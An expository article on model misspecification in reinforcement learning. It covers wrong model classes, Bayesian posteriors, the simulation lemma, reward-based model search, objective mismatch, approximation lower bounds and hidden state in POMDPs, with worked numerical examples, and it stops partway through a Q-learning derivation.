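# Model misspecification in reinforcement learning and whether Bayesian posteriors over models can handle it

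## What does it mean for a reinforcement learner's model to be wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a number, the reward. Its aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Examples include a robot learning to walk and a program that decides when to sell shares.

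The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a rule for the reward. Both rules depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value. Distant rewards usually count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a discount of 1% per step, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

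*Generalized Bayesian deep reinforcement learning* (Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues, 2024) uses a small MDP called the chain task as a demonstration. The task has five states in a row. The agent starts at the left end, where the reward averages 0.2 per step. The three middle states give no reward, and the right end gives a reward of 1. The action "advance" moves the agent one state to the right, or keeps it at the right end if it is already there. The action "return" sends it back to the start. With probability 0.2, an action has the other action's effect instead. In the long run, an agent that always returns averages a reward of about 0.16 per step, and one that always advances averages about 0.45.

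Working that out takes only arithmetic if the agent knows the probabilities. Usually it does not, and it can proceed in two ways. A model-free learner estimates values, or adjusts its policy, directly from experience. A model-based learner builds a model of how the next state and reward depend on the current state and action, then uses it to plan. Model-based learning tends to need far fewer interactions with the real environment, which matters when each interaction adds wear to a robot, but the resulting plan depends on how accurate the model is.

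The standard measure of success is regret, the reward the agent loses compared with acting optimally in the true environment from the start. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with classical statistics, which scores a method by how well it fits the data. A model-based learner typically chooses its model by fit, but its user judges the learner by regret.

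### One true candidate, or none

No learner can consider every conceivable environment, so each is limited to a model class, the set of models it can represent. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) describes this class as the set of models that the learning algorithm could produce. The problem is realisable if the true environment is in the class; otherwise, the class is misspecified. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) makes the same distinction for an agent that picks an action each period, sees the consequence and updates its beliefs.

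Suppose the learner in the chain task knows everything except how often actions slip. It assumes that the slip probability is below one half and the same in all five states. In the original task, the learner faces ordinary uncertainty, because one of the values it considers is true. If it counts slips for long enough, its estimate will approach that value, 0.2.

If actions instead slip with probability 0.6 in the fourth state, just before the big reward, and 0.1 in the other four, the learner's model is wrong because it still assumes one slip probability for all five states. If its data cover the states equally, it sees a slip on a fifth of its steps and settles on 0.2, as before, although no state now has that slip probability. More data will only make it more confident in this estimate. The mistake also reduces reward. In the fourth state an action usually has the opposite of its intended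 effect, so the best move there is "return", and no model in the class leads to that choice. An agent that always advances earns about 0.49 per step, while the optimal policy earns about 0.59, and this gap persists for as long as the agent runs.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) set out statisticians' names for these situations in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*. A problem is M-closed when the true model is on the list but nobody knows which entry it is. It is M-complete when the true model is not on the list and the analyst has a fuller description of it, but keeps to the list for convenience. It is M-open when the true model is not on the list and the analyst cannot write it down, as with a robot in a kitchen.

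How far off a model is can be put as a number. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-likelihood lost by predicting with one distribution when another generates the data:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^\star \,\|\, P_\theta)=\sum_{s'}P^\star(s'\mid s,a)\,\log\frac{P^\star(s'\mid s,a)}{P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)}$$

Here $P^\star$ gives the true probability of the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_\theta$ gives the model's. The divergence is zero only if the two agree. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages it over the states and actions that a policy visits, and defines the degree of misspecification as the smallest average that any model in the class can reach. This is 0 for the original chain and about 0.106 (using natural logarithms) for the altered chain with equal visits to all five states.

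The best-fit model is the one that reaches the minimum, and it depends on where the data come from. If 70 per cent of the learner's data came from the fourth state, the best-fit slip probability would be 0.45 instead of 0.2. The floor is the same either way.

A learner need not settle on one model, however. It can start with a prior, a probability $p(M_k)$ for each candidate $M_k$, and revise it on the data $D$ by Bayes' rule:

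$$p(M_k\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid M_k)\,p(M_k)}{\sum_j p(D\mid M_j)\,p(M_j)}$$

The result is the posterior, in which candidate models gain weight to the extent that they made the observed data probable. With each step, the log-odds of the true model against a rival rise on average by the rival's KL divergence from the true model. In the original chain, suppose a learner starts out thinking a slip probability of 0.1 is a million times more likely than the true 0.2. The divergence is about 0.044 per step, so it takes roughly 310 steps to bring the odds to even.

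The denominator in Bayes' rule sums over only the candidate models, so their posterior probabilities always add up to one. A posterior of 0.99 is therefore relative to the other candidates, and Bayes' rule assigns no probability to the possibility that all of them are wrong. On the altered floor, the learner can become almost certain that the slip probability is close to 0.2.

### Ways of being wrong

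The altered chain has the wrong form of dynamics because the equations lack a term that the world has. Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues built such cases deliberately in *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes*. In one simulation a rock slows a car, and in another a downward wind pushes on a pole that the agent has to balance. The standard equations for the pole have parameters for masses and lengths but none for wind, so no parameter values make them correct. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* points out that such a model may also generate states that never occur in reality and for which the reward is undefined.

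Missing state variables cause a different problem, because they can make the process the agent observes non-Markov. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011), in *On Learning with Imperfect Representations*, give the example of a football player with a restricted field of view. Even a complete snapshot of the pitch would not show how fast anyone is moving, so two situations that look identical can develop differently after the same action. Such problems, called partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), are very common. In 11 of the 20 practical applications that Kalyanakrishnan and Stone surveyed, part of the state was hidden from the agent. Murphy remarks that the Markov assumption is not restrictive in principle, since the state can always include the entire past, but a practical description of the state leaves most of the past out.

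The prior can also be wrong, even if the models are not. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) treats this as a kind of misspecification, in which the agent has the correct probabilities for the data under each candidate model but puts the wrong weights on the candidates. This is less serious as long as the true model has some weight, because data can then correct the weights, as in the 310 steps above. But if the true model starts with zero weight, it stays at zero, because Bayes' rule can only multiply that weight, and the class is misspecified in the full sense.

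The priors on a model's parameters also affect the model's posterior probability, though less visibly. Yao and colleagues describe a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1, under a bell-shaped prior with a scale of 10. Widening the scale to 100 barely changes the estimate but cuts the model's posterior probability by a factor of about ten.

Finally, the environment may respond to the agent. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) distinguish decision problems in which a fixed process generates the data from those in which the process changes over time, perhaps in reaction to what the learner does. For example, a penalty taker might find that shooting left scores 80 per cent of the time and so always shoot left. The goalkeeper notices, and the scoring rate falls. If the goalkeeper reacts only to past shots, the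 goalkeeper's memory is a hidden state variable, and including it would complete the description. If the opponent can inspect the policy itself, say by reading the program's code, no record of past play is enough to complete the description.

The workshop *From Bad Models to Good Policies* (NIPS, 2014) was an early attempt to treat these problems together. Its organisers asked how misspecified models could "be made to lead to good policies", and complained that theory had mostly dealt with well-specified ones. They counted a model as misspecified if nobody could tractably solve it, if solving it gave an unacceptable policy, or if it clearly failed to describe the data perfectly. They also included badly chosen high-level actions, which some agents combine into longer plans. Under this definition, a true model that is too large to solve is misspecified. That makes the definition awkward for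 studying posteriors, where what matters is whether the true model is among the candidates. *Generalised entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014), a paper for the workshop, started from the difficulty of specifying prior beliefs and examined planning for the worst-case prior.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) observes that formal guarantees for interactive learning still often require strong assumptions about the environment. It considers an agent that must learn directly from the real world when its models do not include that world.

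### A wrong model and a bad policy

A wrong model does not always produce a bad policy, and when it does, the fault can lie in two places. Joseph and colleagues, who go on to choose models by the reward they earn instead of by fit, separate them. Representational bias is the gap between the optimal policy and the best policy that any model in the class would yield. Learning bias is the further gap between that best available policy and the one the learner actually ends up with. (Kalyanakrishnan and Stone use "representational bias" for something else, namely how heavily a learning method depends on having a good representation.)

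The altered chain shows both biases. The optimal policy earns 0.59 per step. The best policy the model class can yield is to always advance, which earns 0.49, so the representational bias is about 0.10. A learner whose data cover the states equally earns 0.49 and has no learning bias. The learner with 70 per cent of its data from the fourth state estimates a slip probability of 0.45. If actions slipped that often, staying at the start to collect the small reward would be slightly better than advancing, so the learner plans to stay. In the actual chain this earns 0.33. The learning bias is therefore 0.16, although the class contains a model that leads to always advancing and the learner made no statistical error.

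The size of the modelling error is a poor guide to the size of the loss, and learning bias can appear even where representational bias is zero. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (2020) studies a simpler kind of problem, in which each decision does not affect the next situation. In its example, the true rewards are not linear, but the best linear approximation still picks the right action in every case. The paper also shows that LinUCB, a standard algorithm that fits a linear model and favours actions whose reward could plausibly be high, can become confident in a high-regret policy in other cases, however small the approximation error. Conversely, *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies highly misspecified problems, including MDPs, in which standard algorithms still learn the optimal policy.

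Keeping a posterior over models, instead of one best-fit model, is supposed to have three benefits. The first is robustness. A policy that does tolerably well under every model with appreciable weight ought to do tolerably well in a world that resembles those models, even if it matches none exactly. The second is model selection. As data accumulate, the weight should move towards the models that are most useful to act on. The third is that the agent never has to commit to one model. Yao and colleagues note that picking a single model can be unstable and waste information. An agent with a posterior can instead hedge between candidates until the data distinguish them. The value of hedging depends on how the candidates differ. On the altered floor they differ in the slip probability, but they all make advancing the right move from the fourth state.

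## How much can a wrong model of the dynamics cost?

In the altered chain, a learner that assumed a single slip probability lost a sixth of the reward it could have earned, and nearly half when most of its data came from the fourth state. A more general answer requires a bound on how much a policy's value can change when the model's transition probabilities are slightly off. The standard bound is the simulation lemma, which *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) traces to Kearns and Singh (2002).

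### How errors compound

Suppose the model has the right rewards, all between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and only its transition probabilities are wrong. The total-variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. In the chain, an action has two possible results, so the distance is the difference in slip probability. If the model's slip probability is 0.2 everywhere, the distance is 0.4 in the fourth state of the altered chain and 0.1 in the others. Let $e$ be the largest distance over all states and actions.

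Now fix a policy $\pi$, and write $V^\pi(s)$ for its true value from state $s$ and $V^\pi_\theta(s)$ for its value in the model. Both start with the same immediate reward, so they differ only in what comes next. With $\gamma$ for the discount, the difference splits into two terms:

$$V^\pi(s)-V^\pi_\theta(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P^\star}\!\left[V^\pi(s')-V^\pi_\theta(s')\right]+\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{P^\star}\!\left[V^\pi_\theta(s')\right]-\mathbb{E}_{P_\theta}\!\left[V^\pi_\theta(s')\right]\right)$$

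The first term is the same gap one step later. The second comes from averaging over the wrong next states. Values lie between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a probability of $e$ from some states to others changes an average by at most $eR_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap at any state, then $\Delta\le\gamma\Delta+\gamma eR_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma:

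$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma\,e\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount of $\gamma=0.99$, an error of $e=0.01$ and a maximum reward of 1, no policy can have a value above 100, and the bound on the error in a policy's estimated value is 99. A model that is within one percentage point on every transition may therefore be almost useless for estimating that value. The bound is this large because $1-\gamma$ is squared in its denominator. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects the number of steps on which the model can be wrong, about 100 at this discount, and the other reflects how much future reward a single wrong transition can affect.

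For example, a machine might earn a reward of 1 per step but have a 1% chance at each step of breaking down for good. The model is correct except that it leaves out breakdowns. With a discount factor of 0.99, the machine is worth 100 in the model and about 50 in reality. A simulated run matches a real one until the real machine breaks down. The chance that it is still working is 90% after 10 steps, 50% after 69 and 37% after 100.

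A gap of about 50 is the largest that an error of 0.01 can produce at this discount. The lemma's bound is twice as high because it adds a new error at every step, even after the simulated and real runs have diverged. For very small errors, the bound is close to the actual gap. If the machine breaks with probability 0.0001, the gap is 0.98 and the bound is 0.99.

A learner that plans with the model can lose up to twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the value of the policy the learner chooses and also underestimate the value of the best one. Suppose a second machine gives a reward of 0.99 per step and never breaks, so it is worth 99. The first machine is worth 100 in the model, so the learner picks it and loses about half of the value it could have had.

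The lemma can also be far too pessimistic. For the altered chain with a slip estimate of 0.2, it gives a bound of 3,960, although no policy is worth more than 100. Always advancing is worth 43.5 from the start state in the model and 46.5 in reality, so the actual error is about 3. The error is small because the model has too many slips in four of the states and too few in the other, and the effects on value largely cancel.

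In practice nobody knows the largest error over all states. A learner has data from some earlier policy, fits a model to them, and then wants to evaluate a different policy. Wei and colleagues give a version of the lemma for this situation:

$$|J_\theta(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}+2\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{policy}}}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the policy's expected return, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ bounds the model's average KL divergence from the truth on the kind of data collected, and $\varepsilon_{\text{policy}}$ bounds the divergence between the new policy and the old one at any state. In a misspecified class the first term never reaches zero. The second grows as the new policy departs from the old one, which is usually the point of learning. With the same discount and rewards as before, the first term alone passes 100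 once the KL divergence exceeds about 0.00005. The lowest divergence possible for the altered chain was 0.106, well above that threshold.

Errors can also compound when a model simulates many steps, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. A small error can carry the simulation into states that the data barely covered, where the model's errors are larger and carry it further from the true trajectory. Planning makes this worse, because a search for high predicted reward tends to find plans whose reward the model overestimates. The survey *World Models* (2026) still lists compounding error among the open problems of planning with learned models. It adds that long predictions drift faster when the models leave out details that matter for the decision.

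### The best fit and the best policy

The lemma suggests making the model as accurate as possible. This works if the model class contains the true dynamics and there is enough data. If the class is misspecified, every model in it has some error, and choosing a model means choosing how that error is distributed across states and actions.

In the altered chain, the learner that got most of its data from the fourth state estimated a slip probability of 0.45 and stayed at the start. Any estimate below about 0.415 would have led it to advance and earn more. But after 100 steps, that learner's data are about eight million times more likely under 0.45 than under 0.2, the estimate from evenly spread data.

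Joseph and colleagues proposed reward-based model search, which chooses a model by the reward it leads to. Planning with each setting of the model's parameters produces a policy, and the search looks for the setting whose policy earns the most reward, whether or not the model predicts well.

Each policy's return is estimated from recorded data, which avoids running every policy on the real system. The procedure starts at the initial state and takes the action the policy chooses there. It then finds the recorded transition that most closely matches that state and action, moves to the state that followed in the recording, and repeats. Each recorded transition can be used only once. This produces an artificial episode made of recorded transitions. The policy's score is the average return over ten such episodes. The model under evaluation is not used in the scoring, so its errors cannot inflate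 the score of its own policy.

The search is a hill climb. It nudges one parameter up and down, moves in whichever direction scores better, and halves the step size when no move helps. It restarts from many random points and from the maximum-likelihood model, the one that makes the recorded data most probable. With infinitely dense data and unlimited computation, this removes learning bias. With limited data, the guarantee holds only on average over datasets, and the argument for it assumes that the search ignores gains smaller than the estimator's possible error, but the published algorithm accepts any estimated gain.

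The first test was mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to drive back and forth in a valley to get over the hill on the right. The car receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal, and an episode lasts at most 500 steps, so a return of −500 means it never got there. Joseph and colleagues added a rock that reduces the car's speed by an amount $c$, and a second valley on the left where the force of the slope is four times as strong. The learners used the standard equations, which have no term for the rock, and had to fit both valleys with the same two parameters. They learned from 2,500 episodes of random driving.

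| Effect of the rock, $c$ | Maximum likelihood | Maximum likelihood without left-valley data | Reward-based search | Planning with the true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −500 | −98 | −100 | −98 |
| 0.005 | −500 | −182 | −123 | −123 |
| 0.01 | −500 | −500 | −116 | −107 |
| 0.03 | −500 | −500 | −241 | −154 |
| 0.04 | −500 | −500 | −481 | −156 |
| 0.05 | −500 | −500 | −500 | −500 |

The gap at $c=0.005$, −500 against −123, comes more from the second valley than from the rock. Maximum likelihood fails even without the rock, because data from a valley that a good driver never enters pull the shared parameters away from values that would work. When the experimenters removed those data, maximum likelihood matched the true model when there was no rock and reached −182 at $c=0.005$. With a rock twice as strong, it failed completely, while reward-based search still came close to the true model.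 Both kinds of misspecification therefore hurt performance here, and in a real system nobody may know which data to remove.

At $c=0.005$, the small model fit by maximum likelihood to all the data still scored −500 even after 5,000 episodes. A much larger model, a table over a fine grid of the car's positions and speeds, eventually matched the true model's performance, but it needed roughly ten times as much data as reward-based search. After 500 episodes, the table scored −468 and reward-based search scored −135.

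In the second test, the agent had to balance a pole against an unmodelled downward wind. The highest possible return is 500. With no wind, all methods scored about 450 to 460. With a wind force of 0.2, maximum likelihood scored 185, reward-based search 390 and the true model 447. At 0.3, maximum likelihood fell to 43, while reward-based search scored 385. The small model again limited performance. At a force of 0.2, reward-based search reached only 387 after 20,000 episodes, so some representational bias remained, while the tabular model matched the true one after about 50,000.

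The last test used a real flat plate in a channel of flowing water, hinged at its trailing edge to a motorised cart. The controller had to keep the plate pointing upstream while the current pushed it around. The learners used the ordinary equations for a pole on a cart, which do not account for fluids. Their data were 316 episodes, about 45 minutes, from hand-designed controllers that never kept the plate pointing upstream for more than a few seconds. Reward-based search produced a controller that lasted the full 10 seconds in all ten trials. The maximum-likelihood controller averaged 0.8 seconds and the tabular one 1.1.

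This is strong evidence that a crude model can produce a good policy that fitting by likelihood fails to find. It is less clear how widely the method applies. It needs a sensible measure of distance between states, as well as recorded transitions close to those a good policy would produce. The largest problem tested had only four state variables. The comparison was also with a single model fitted by likelihood, not with a posterior over models. But a posterior weights its candidates by the same likelihood, so it does not inherently favor models whose policies earn more reward.

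### Objective mismatch and value-equivalent models

The same problem occurs with neural networks. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named it in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training maximises the likelihood of the next state, while the controller maximises reward, so a model that predicts well may not lead to high reward. The paper compares likelihood with reward across 1,000 trained models of a simulated cart and pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Models with higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to produce more reward, but the relationship largely disappeared on data spread across the whole state space.

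Another experiment started with a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The altered model earned 98, and its likelihood was slightly higher than before. This shows that a model with much lower reward but similar likelihood can exist close to a good one. The experiment did not measure how often ordinary training produces such models, but the scatter among the 3,400 models suggests that less extreme versions are common.

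This mismatch is not always misspecification in the strict sense, because a flexible neural network trained on little data may be able to represent the right model but fail to learn it. More data then help, and the two objectives agree if the model becomes exact. Misspecification makes the disagreement permanent. Wei and colleagues add that, from a Bayesian point of view, learning from single transitions is theoretically optimal, because the transitions contain all the information needed to learn the model and the policy. To achieve this optimality, the agent must plan with its full uncertainty about the parameters, which is usually intractable. The optimality also depends on the prior covering the true environment.

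One remedy is to give more weight to training transitions close to an expert's path. Lambert and colleagues found that this helped their controller learn from small datasets but made results more variable on larger ones. It also requires knowing a nearly optimal path in advance.

A more principled remedy follows from the derivation of the simulation lemma. The model's errors entered only through the second term, the difference between two averages of a value function. The lemma bounded that term by its worst case, but a model can make it zero without having the right probabilities. It only has to satisfy

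$$\mathbb{E}_{P_\theta}\!\left[V(s')\right]=\mathbb{E}_{P^\star}\!\left[V(s')\right]$$

for the value functions that matter to the decision. Such a model is called value-equivalent. If two next states are equally good, it can confuse them at no cost. A model for a delivery robot can be hopeless at predicting birds, for instance, provided birds do not affect deliveries. It follows that a class can be misspecified and still contain a model that is perfect for planning.

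*Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) describes three training methods built on this idea. Value-aware learning replaces likelihood with a loss based on the value function. Policy-aware learning matches the model to the calculation that improves the policy. Value-gradient weighting keeps an ordinary prediction loss but gives errors more weight where a small change in the state would change the value a lot. The game-playing system MuZero also plans with a model that predicts values and does not need to reproduce what the next position looks like. Value equivalence was the largest of the four families of remedies that Wei and colleagues found in their survey of 46 papers.

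These methods are circular because the learner needs the value function to train the model and the model to find the value function. If the first estimate of value is poor, the model may become accurate in the wrong places. A value-equivalent model is also specific to its task. A robot whose goal changes to photographing birds will need a new model, while one that had learned the actual dynamics could plan again with the same model.

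A posterior can be based on such a loss. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers* uses a generalised posterior that can weight models by any pointwise loss, and notes that value-gradient weights would fit into it. The posterior would then no longer give the probability that each model is true, but this matters little if all the models are wrong.

Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, found the same mismatch in simulated people used as training partners for robots. They built eight models of drivers and six of a person handing over an object, trained a policy with each, and tested every policy against separately fitted versions of all the models in its task. No measure of realism reliably identified the best training partner. In every configuration of the handover task they tried, the model that scored best on one common measure of similarity to human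 data was the worst training partner of the six.

A more realistic driver model sometimes produced a worse policy. Against one standard driver model, the policy trained on that same type of driver earned less than policies trained on five other types. Three of those five driver types crashed in 45 to 63 per cent of simulations, and practice with bad drivers may have made the policies more robust. But drivers who accelerated at random crashed over 90 per cent of the time, and policies learned little from them. The matched policy's lower earnings partly reflect imperfect training, because with an exact model and perfect optimisation, no other training partner could do better. All the tests used simulated people.

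*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that scoring video-prediction models on image quality repeats the same mistake. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) points out that earlier research showed how to train models for decisions but offered no way to compare models that have the same total error in different places.

### Is a nearly right class enough?

How much experience a learner needs to find a good model is a separate question from which model to pick. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a learner can need a very large amount of experience to find a nearly optimal policy, even when the class contains something within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the truth.

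In one example, an agent starts at the root of a tree and turns left or right at each fork. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. After 29 forks there are about 537 million leaves, and the agent can only find the rewarded one by trying them.

Now the learner gets $d$ numbers describing each leaf, called features, and predicts the leaf's reward as a weighted sum of them. With about 16,000 random features, whichever leaf pays, some set of weights predicts its reward correctly and every other leaf's reward to within 0.1. The class therefore always contains a good approximation. But those weights are the features of the paying leaf, so the learner cannot find them without first finding that leaf.

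In general, for a tree with $H$ levels, a learner that wants to get within one half of the optimal reward with probability 0.9 may need a number of episodes of the order of

$$\min\{|S|,\;2^H,\;\exp(d\varepsilon^2/16)\}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. The result holds even if the agent knows the transitions perfectly and only the reward is unknown.

Du and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for learning models, where the model class approximates every individual transition probability and expected reward to within $\varepsilon$. They point out that this is a weak kind of closeness. With 1,000 possible next states, errors of 0.001 on each can add up to a total-variation distance of 0.5. If the class is close in total variation, some algorithms tolerate the error and need only a polynomial number of samples. The simulation lemma also measures error in total variation, so these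 lower bounds do not contradict it.

The tree is more worrying if it is typical. Du and colleagues argue that it is, because almost any random choice of features makes it hard. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, reply that it is hard because the features are random. Features drawn without regard to where the reward is contain no information about it, yet with enough of them a good approximation exists anyway. A small error is therefore weak evidence that the features are informative unless there are also few of them. Van Roy and Dong combine the error and the number of features into one measure, $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, which is about 13 in the tree above. They show that when it is small enough (0.01 is sufficient), a learner can find a good action in a number of trials that does not depend on how many actions there are.

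*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows how the number of trials a learner needs depends on how close to the best reward it must get. The learner tries actions one at a time, observes their rewards without noise, and knows that a linear function of $d$ features predicts every reward to within $\varepsilon$. Finding an action within slightly more than $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the best takes at most about $4d\log\log d+16$ trials. With 100 features and an error of 0.001, the learner can get within about 0.03 of the best reward after some 630 trials, even if there are billions of actions. But getting within roughly $\varepsilon$ can take a number of trials that grows exponentially with $d$. The lower bound is about 100,000 trials for 100 features and at least $10^{50}$ for 1,000.

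Lattimore and colleagues note that in prediction, when the test cases come from the same distribution as the learner's data, the average squared error approaches $\varepsilon^2$ with no extra factor for the dimension. But a decision-maker searches for the action with the highest predicted reward, and a low average error does not guarantee a low error at that action.

The extra factor of $\sqrt d$ carries over to longer problems. With a simulator that can start from any state, and features that approximate the values of all policies to within $\varepsilon$, they show that a learner can get within the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$ of optimal. At a discount of 0.99, the familiar factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ multiplies the error by 10,000. For a learner that has to earn reward while it learns, their regret bound for a single repeated decision includes a term proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt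 d$ times the number of rounds. Unlike the regret from ordinary uncertainty, this term does not shrink per round as data accumulate.

The reply by Van Roy and Dong therefore addresses only part of the concern. Features that engineers choose, or that a network learns on related tasks, are presumably far from random, but modern networks have very many features. With 10,000 features, keeping $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ at 0.01 requires predictions accurate to 0.0001 for every action, including actions nobody would take.

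Several later results weaken that last requirement. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) replaces the worst error anywhere with the average error $\zeta$ over the states and actions that policies reach. The model can be completely wrong where good policies seldom go. The paper's algorithm keeps a set of plausible models and widens it to allow for misspecification, so that it doesn't discard the best approximation for fitting imperfectly. Over $K$ episodes, the algorithm's regret grows as $\sqrt K+K\zeta$, times a factor that depends on episode length and the complexity of the class. A version of the algorithm does not need to know $\zeta$ in advance. Averaging the error would help with a rock in a corner the car never visits, but much less in the altered chain, where the badly modelled state is on the only route to the big reward.

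The loss can also be smaller when only a few of the $d$ features matter, even if the learner does not know which. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2024) shows that the loss then falls to the order of $H\varepsilon$ for episodes of $H$ steps, without the factor $\sqrt d$, using a number of samples polynomial in $d$. The paper also shows that this is close to the best possible, because reducing the loss by a further factor of $T$ takes a number of samples exponential in $T$. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves regret bounds for agents penalized for straying from a reference policy, but still assumes a limit on the error at every point and leaves the average error over visited states for future work.

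All of these bounds measure the size of the error, but its direction can matter more. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* gives an example with two actions that pay 20 and 18. The learner's model assumes that the first pays exactly three times as much as the second. The fit with the smallest maximum error is off by 8.5 on each action, over four times the difference between them. Yet however often the learner tries each action, the fitted model ranks the first one higher, so the learner always chooses correctly. If the two rewards are swapped, the same model makes the learner choose the wrong action every time, and it loses 2 in reward per round however much data it collects.

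## What goes wrong when part of the state is hidden?

The agent in the altered chain could always see its state. When part of the state is hidden, no fixed rule based only on the visible part gives the right probabilities.

Let $s$ be the true state and $x$ the observation the agent receives, and suppose several states produce the same $x$. After action $a$, the probability of the next observation $x'$ is an average over the states the agent might be in:

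$$P(x'\mid x,a,h)=\sum_s P(s\mid x,h)\,P(x'\mid s,a)$$

Here $h$ is the history of all earlier observations and actions. The last factor is a fixed property of the environment, but the weights change with the history, because the history carries information about the hidden state. The observations are therefore not Markov.

A learner that ignores the history and counts how often $x'$ follows $x$ and $a$ measures an average of these probabilities. That average depends on how often the agent was in each hidden state, and so on the policy that collected the data. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) point out in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* that a model-based learner can gather statistics under one policy and compute the best policy for them, but switching to the new policy changes the transition probabilities, so good results are not guaranteed.

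### A device with a hidden charge

In a simple example, an agent operates a device with a hidden charge. The action "wait" charges the device. The action "push" gives a reward of 1 if the device is charged, and discharges it. The agent gets the same observation at every step, whatever the charge.

Suppose the agent explores by pushing with probability $q$ and waiting otherwise, independently at each step. The device is charged exactly when the previous action was "wait", so it is charged on a fraction $1-q$ of steps. Pushing therefore earns an average reward of $1-q$, and waiting earns 0. If the learner treats its one observation as the full state, pushing looks better for every $q$ below 1. It then pushes forever, earning at most one reward at the start and 0 after that.

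More data will not correct this, because $1-q$ is an accurate estimate of the average reward for a push while the agent keeps exploring. The estimate becomes wrong once the agent pushes all the time. Continuing to explore a little does not help either. An agent that pushes on 95% of steps and waits at random on the rest earns about 0.05 per step, and the learner credits the pushes for these rewards even though each reward depended on an earlier wait.

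Without memory, the agent does best by acting at random. Pushing with probability $p$ earns $p(1-p)$ per step, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at $p=1/2$. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between waiting and pushing and earn 1/2 per step. No policy can do better, because each reward takes one step to charge and one to push. Including the last action in the state makes the process Markov again, and ordinary learning then finds the alternating policy.

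The memoryless model also predicts badly. With $q=1/2$, it gives each push an even chance of reward, although the previous action determines the outcome. This lowers its log-likelihood by about 0.69 per push, so a posterior that included models with memory would soon favour them.

### What Q-learning converges to

The same problem affects model-free learners. Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, keeps an estimate $Q(x,a)$ of the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ at $x$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the best next action:

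$$Q(x,a)\leftarrow Q(x,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(x',a')-Q(x,a)\right]$$

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and suitable step sizes, the estimates converge to the correct values under any exploration policy that keeps trying every action in every state. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) showed that with hidden state they can still converge, but to values that depend on the exploration policy. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024) proved a more general version of this result that assumes no particular hidden structure. The proof assumes that the process is ergodic, meaning that long-run averages converge, and that every observation-action pair keeps recurring with positive frequency.

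Under these conditions, the estimates converge to the solution of

$$\bar Q(x,a)=\bar r(x,a)+\gamma\sum_{x'}\bar P(x'\mid x,a)\max_{a'}\bar Q(x',a')$$

where $\bar r(x,a)$ is the average reward over all the occasions when the agent took action $a$ at $x$, and $\bar P(x'\mid x,a)$ is the share of those occasions on which $x'$ came next. This is the equation for the optimal values of an MDP whose states are the observations. The learner never builds this auxiliary MDP, but it ends up with the optimal policy for it. In a POMDP, the auxiliary transitions are

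$$\bar P(x'\mid x,a)=\sum_s\mu(s\mid x,a)\,P(x'\mid s,a)$$

where $\mu(s\mid x,a)$ is the share of those occasions on which the hidden state was $s$, under the exploration policy.

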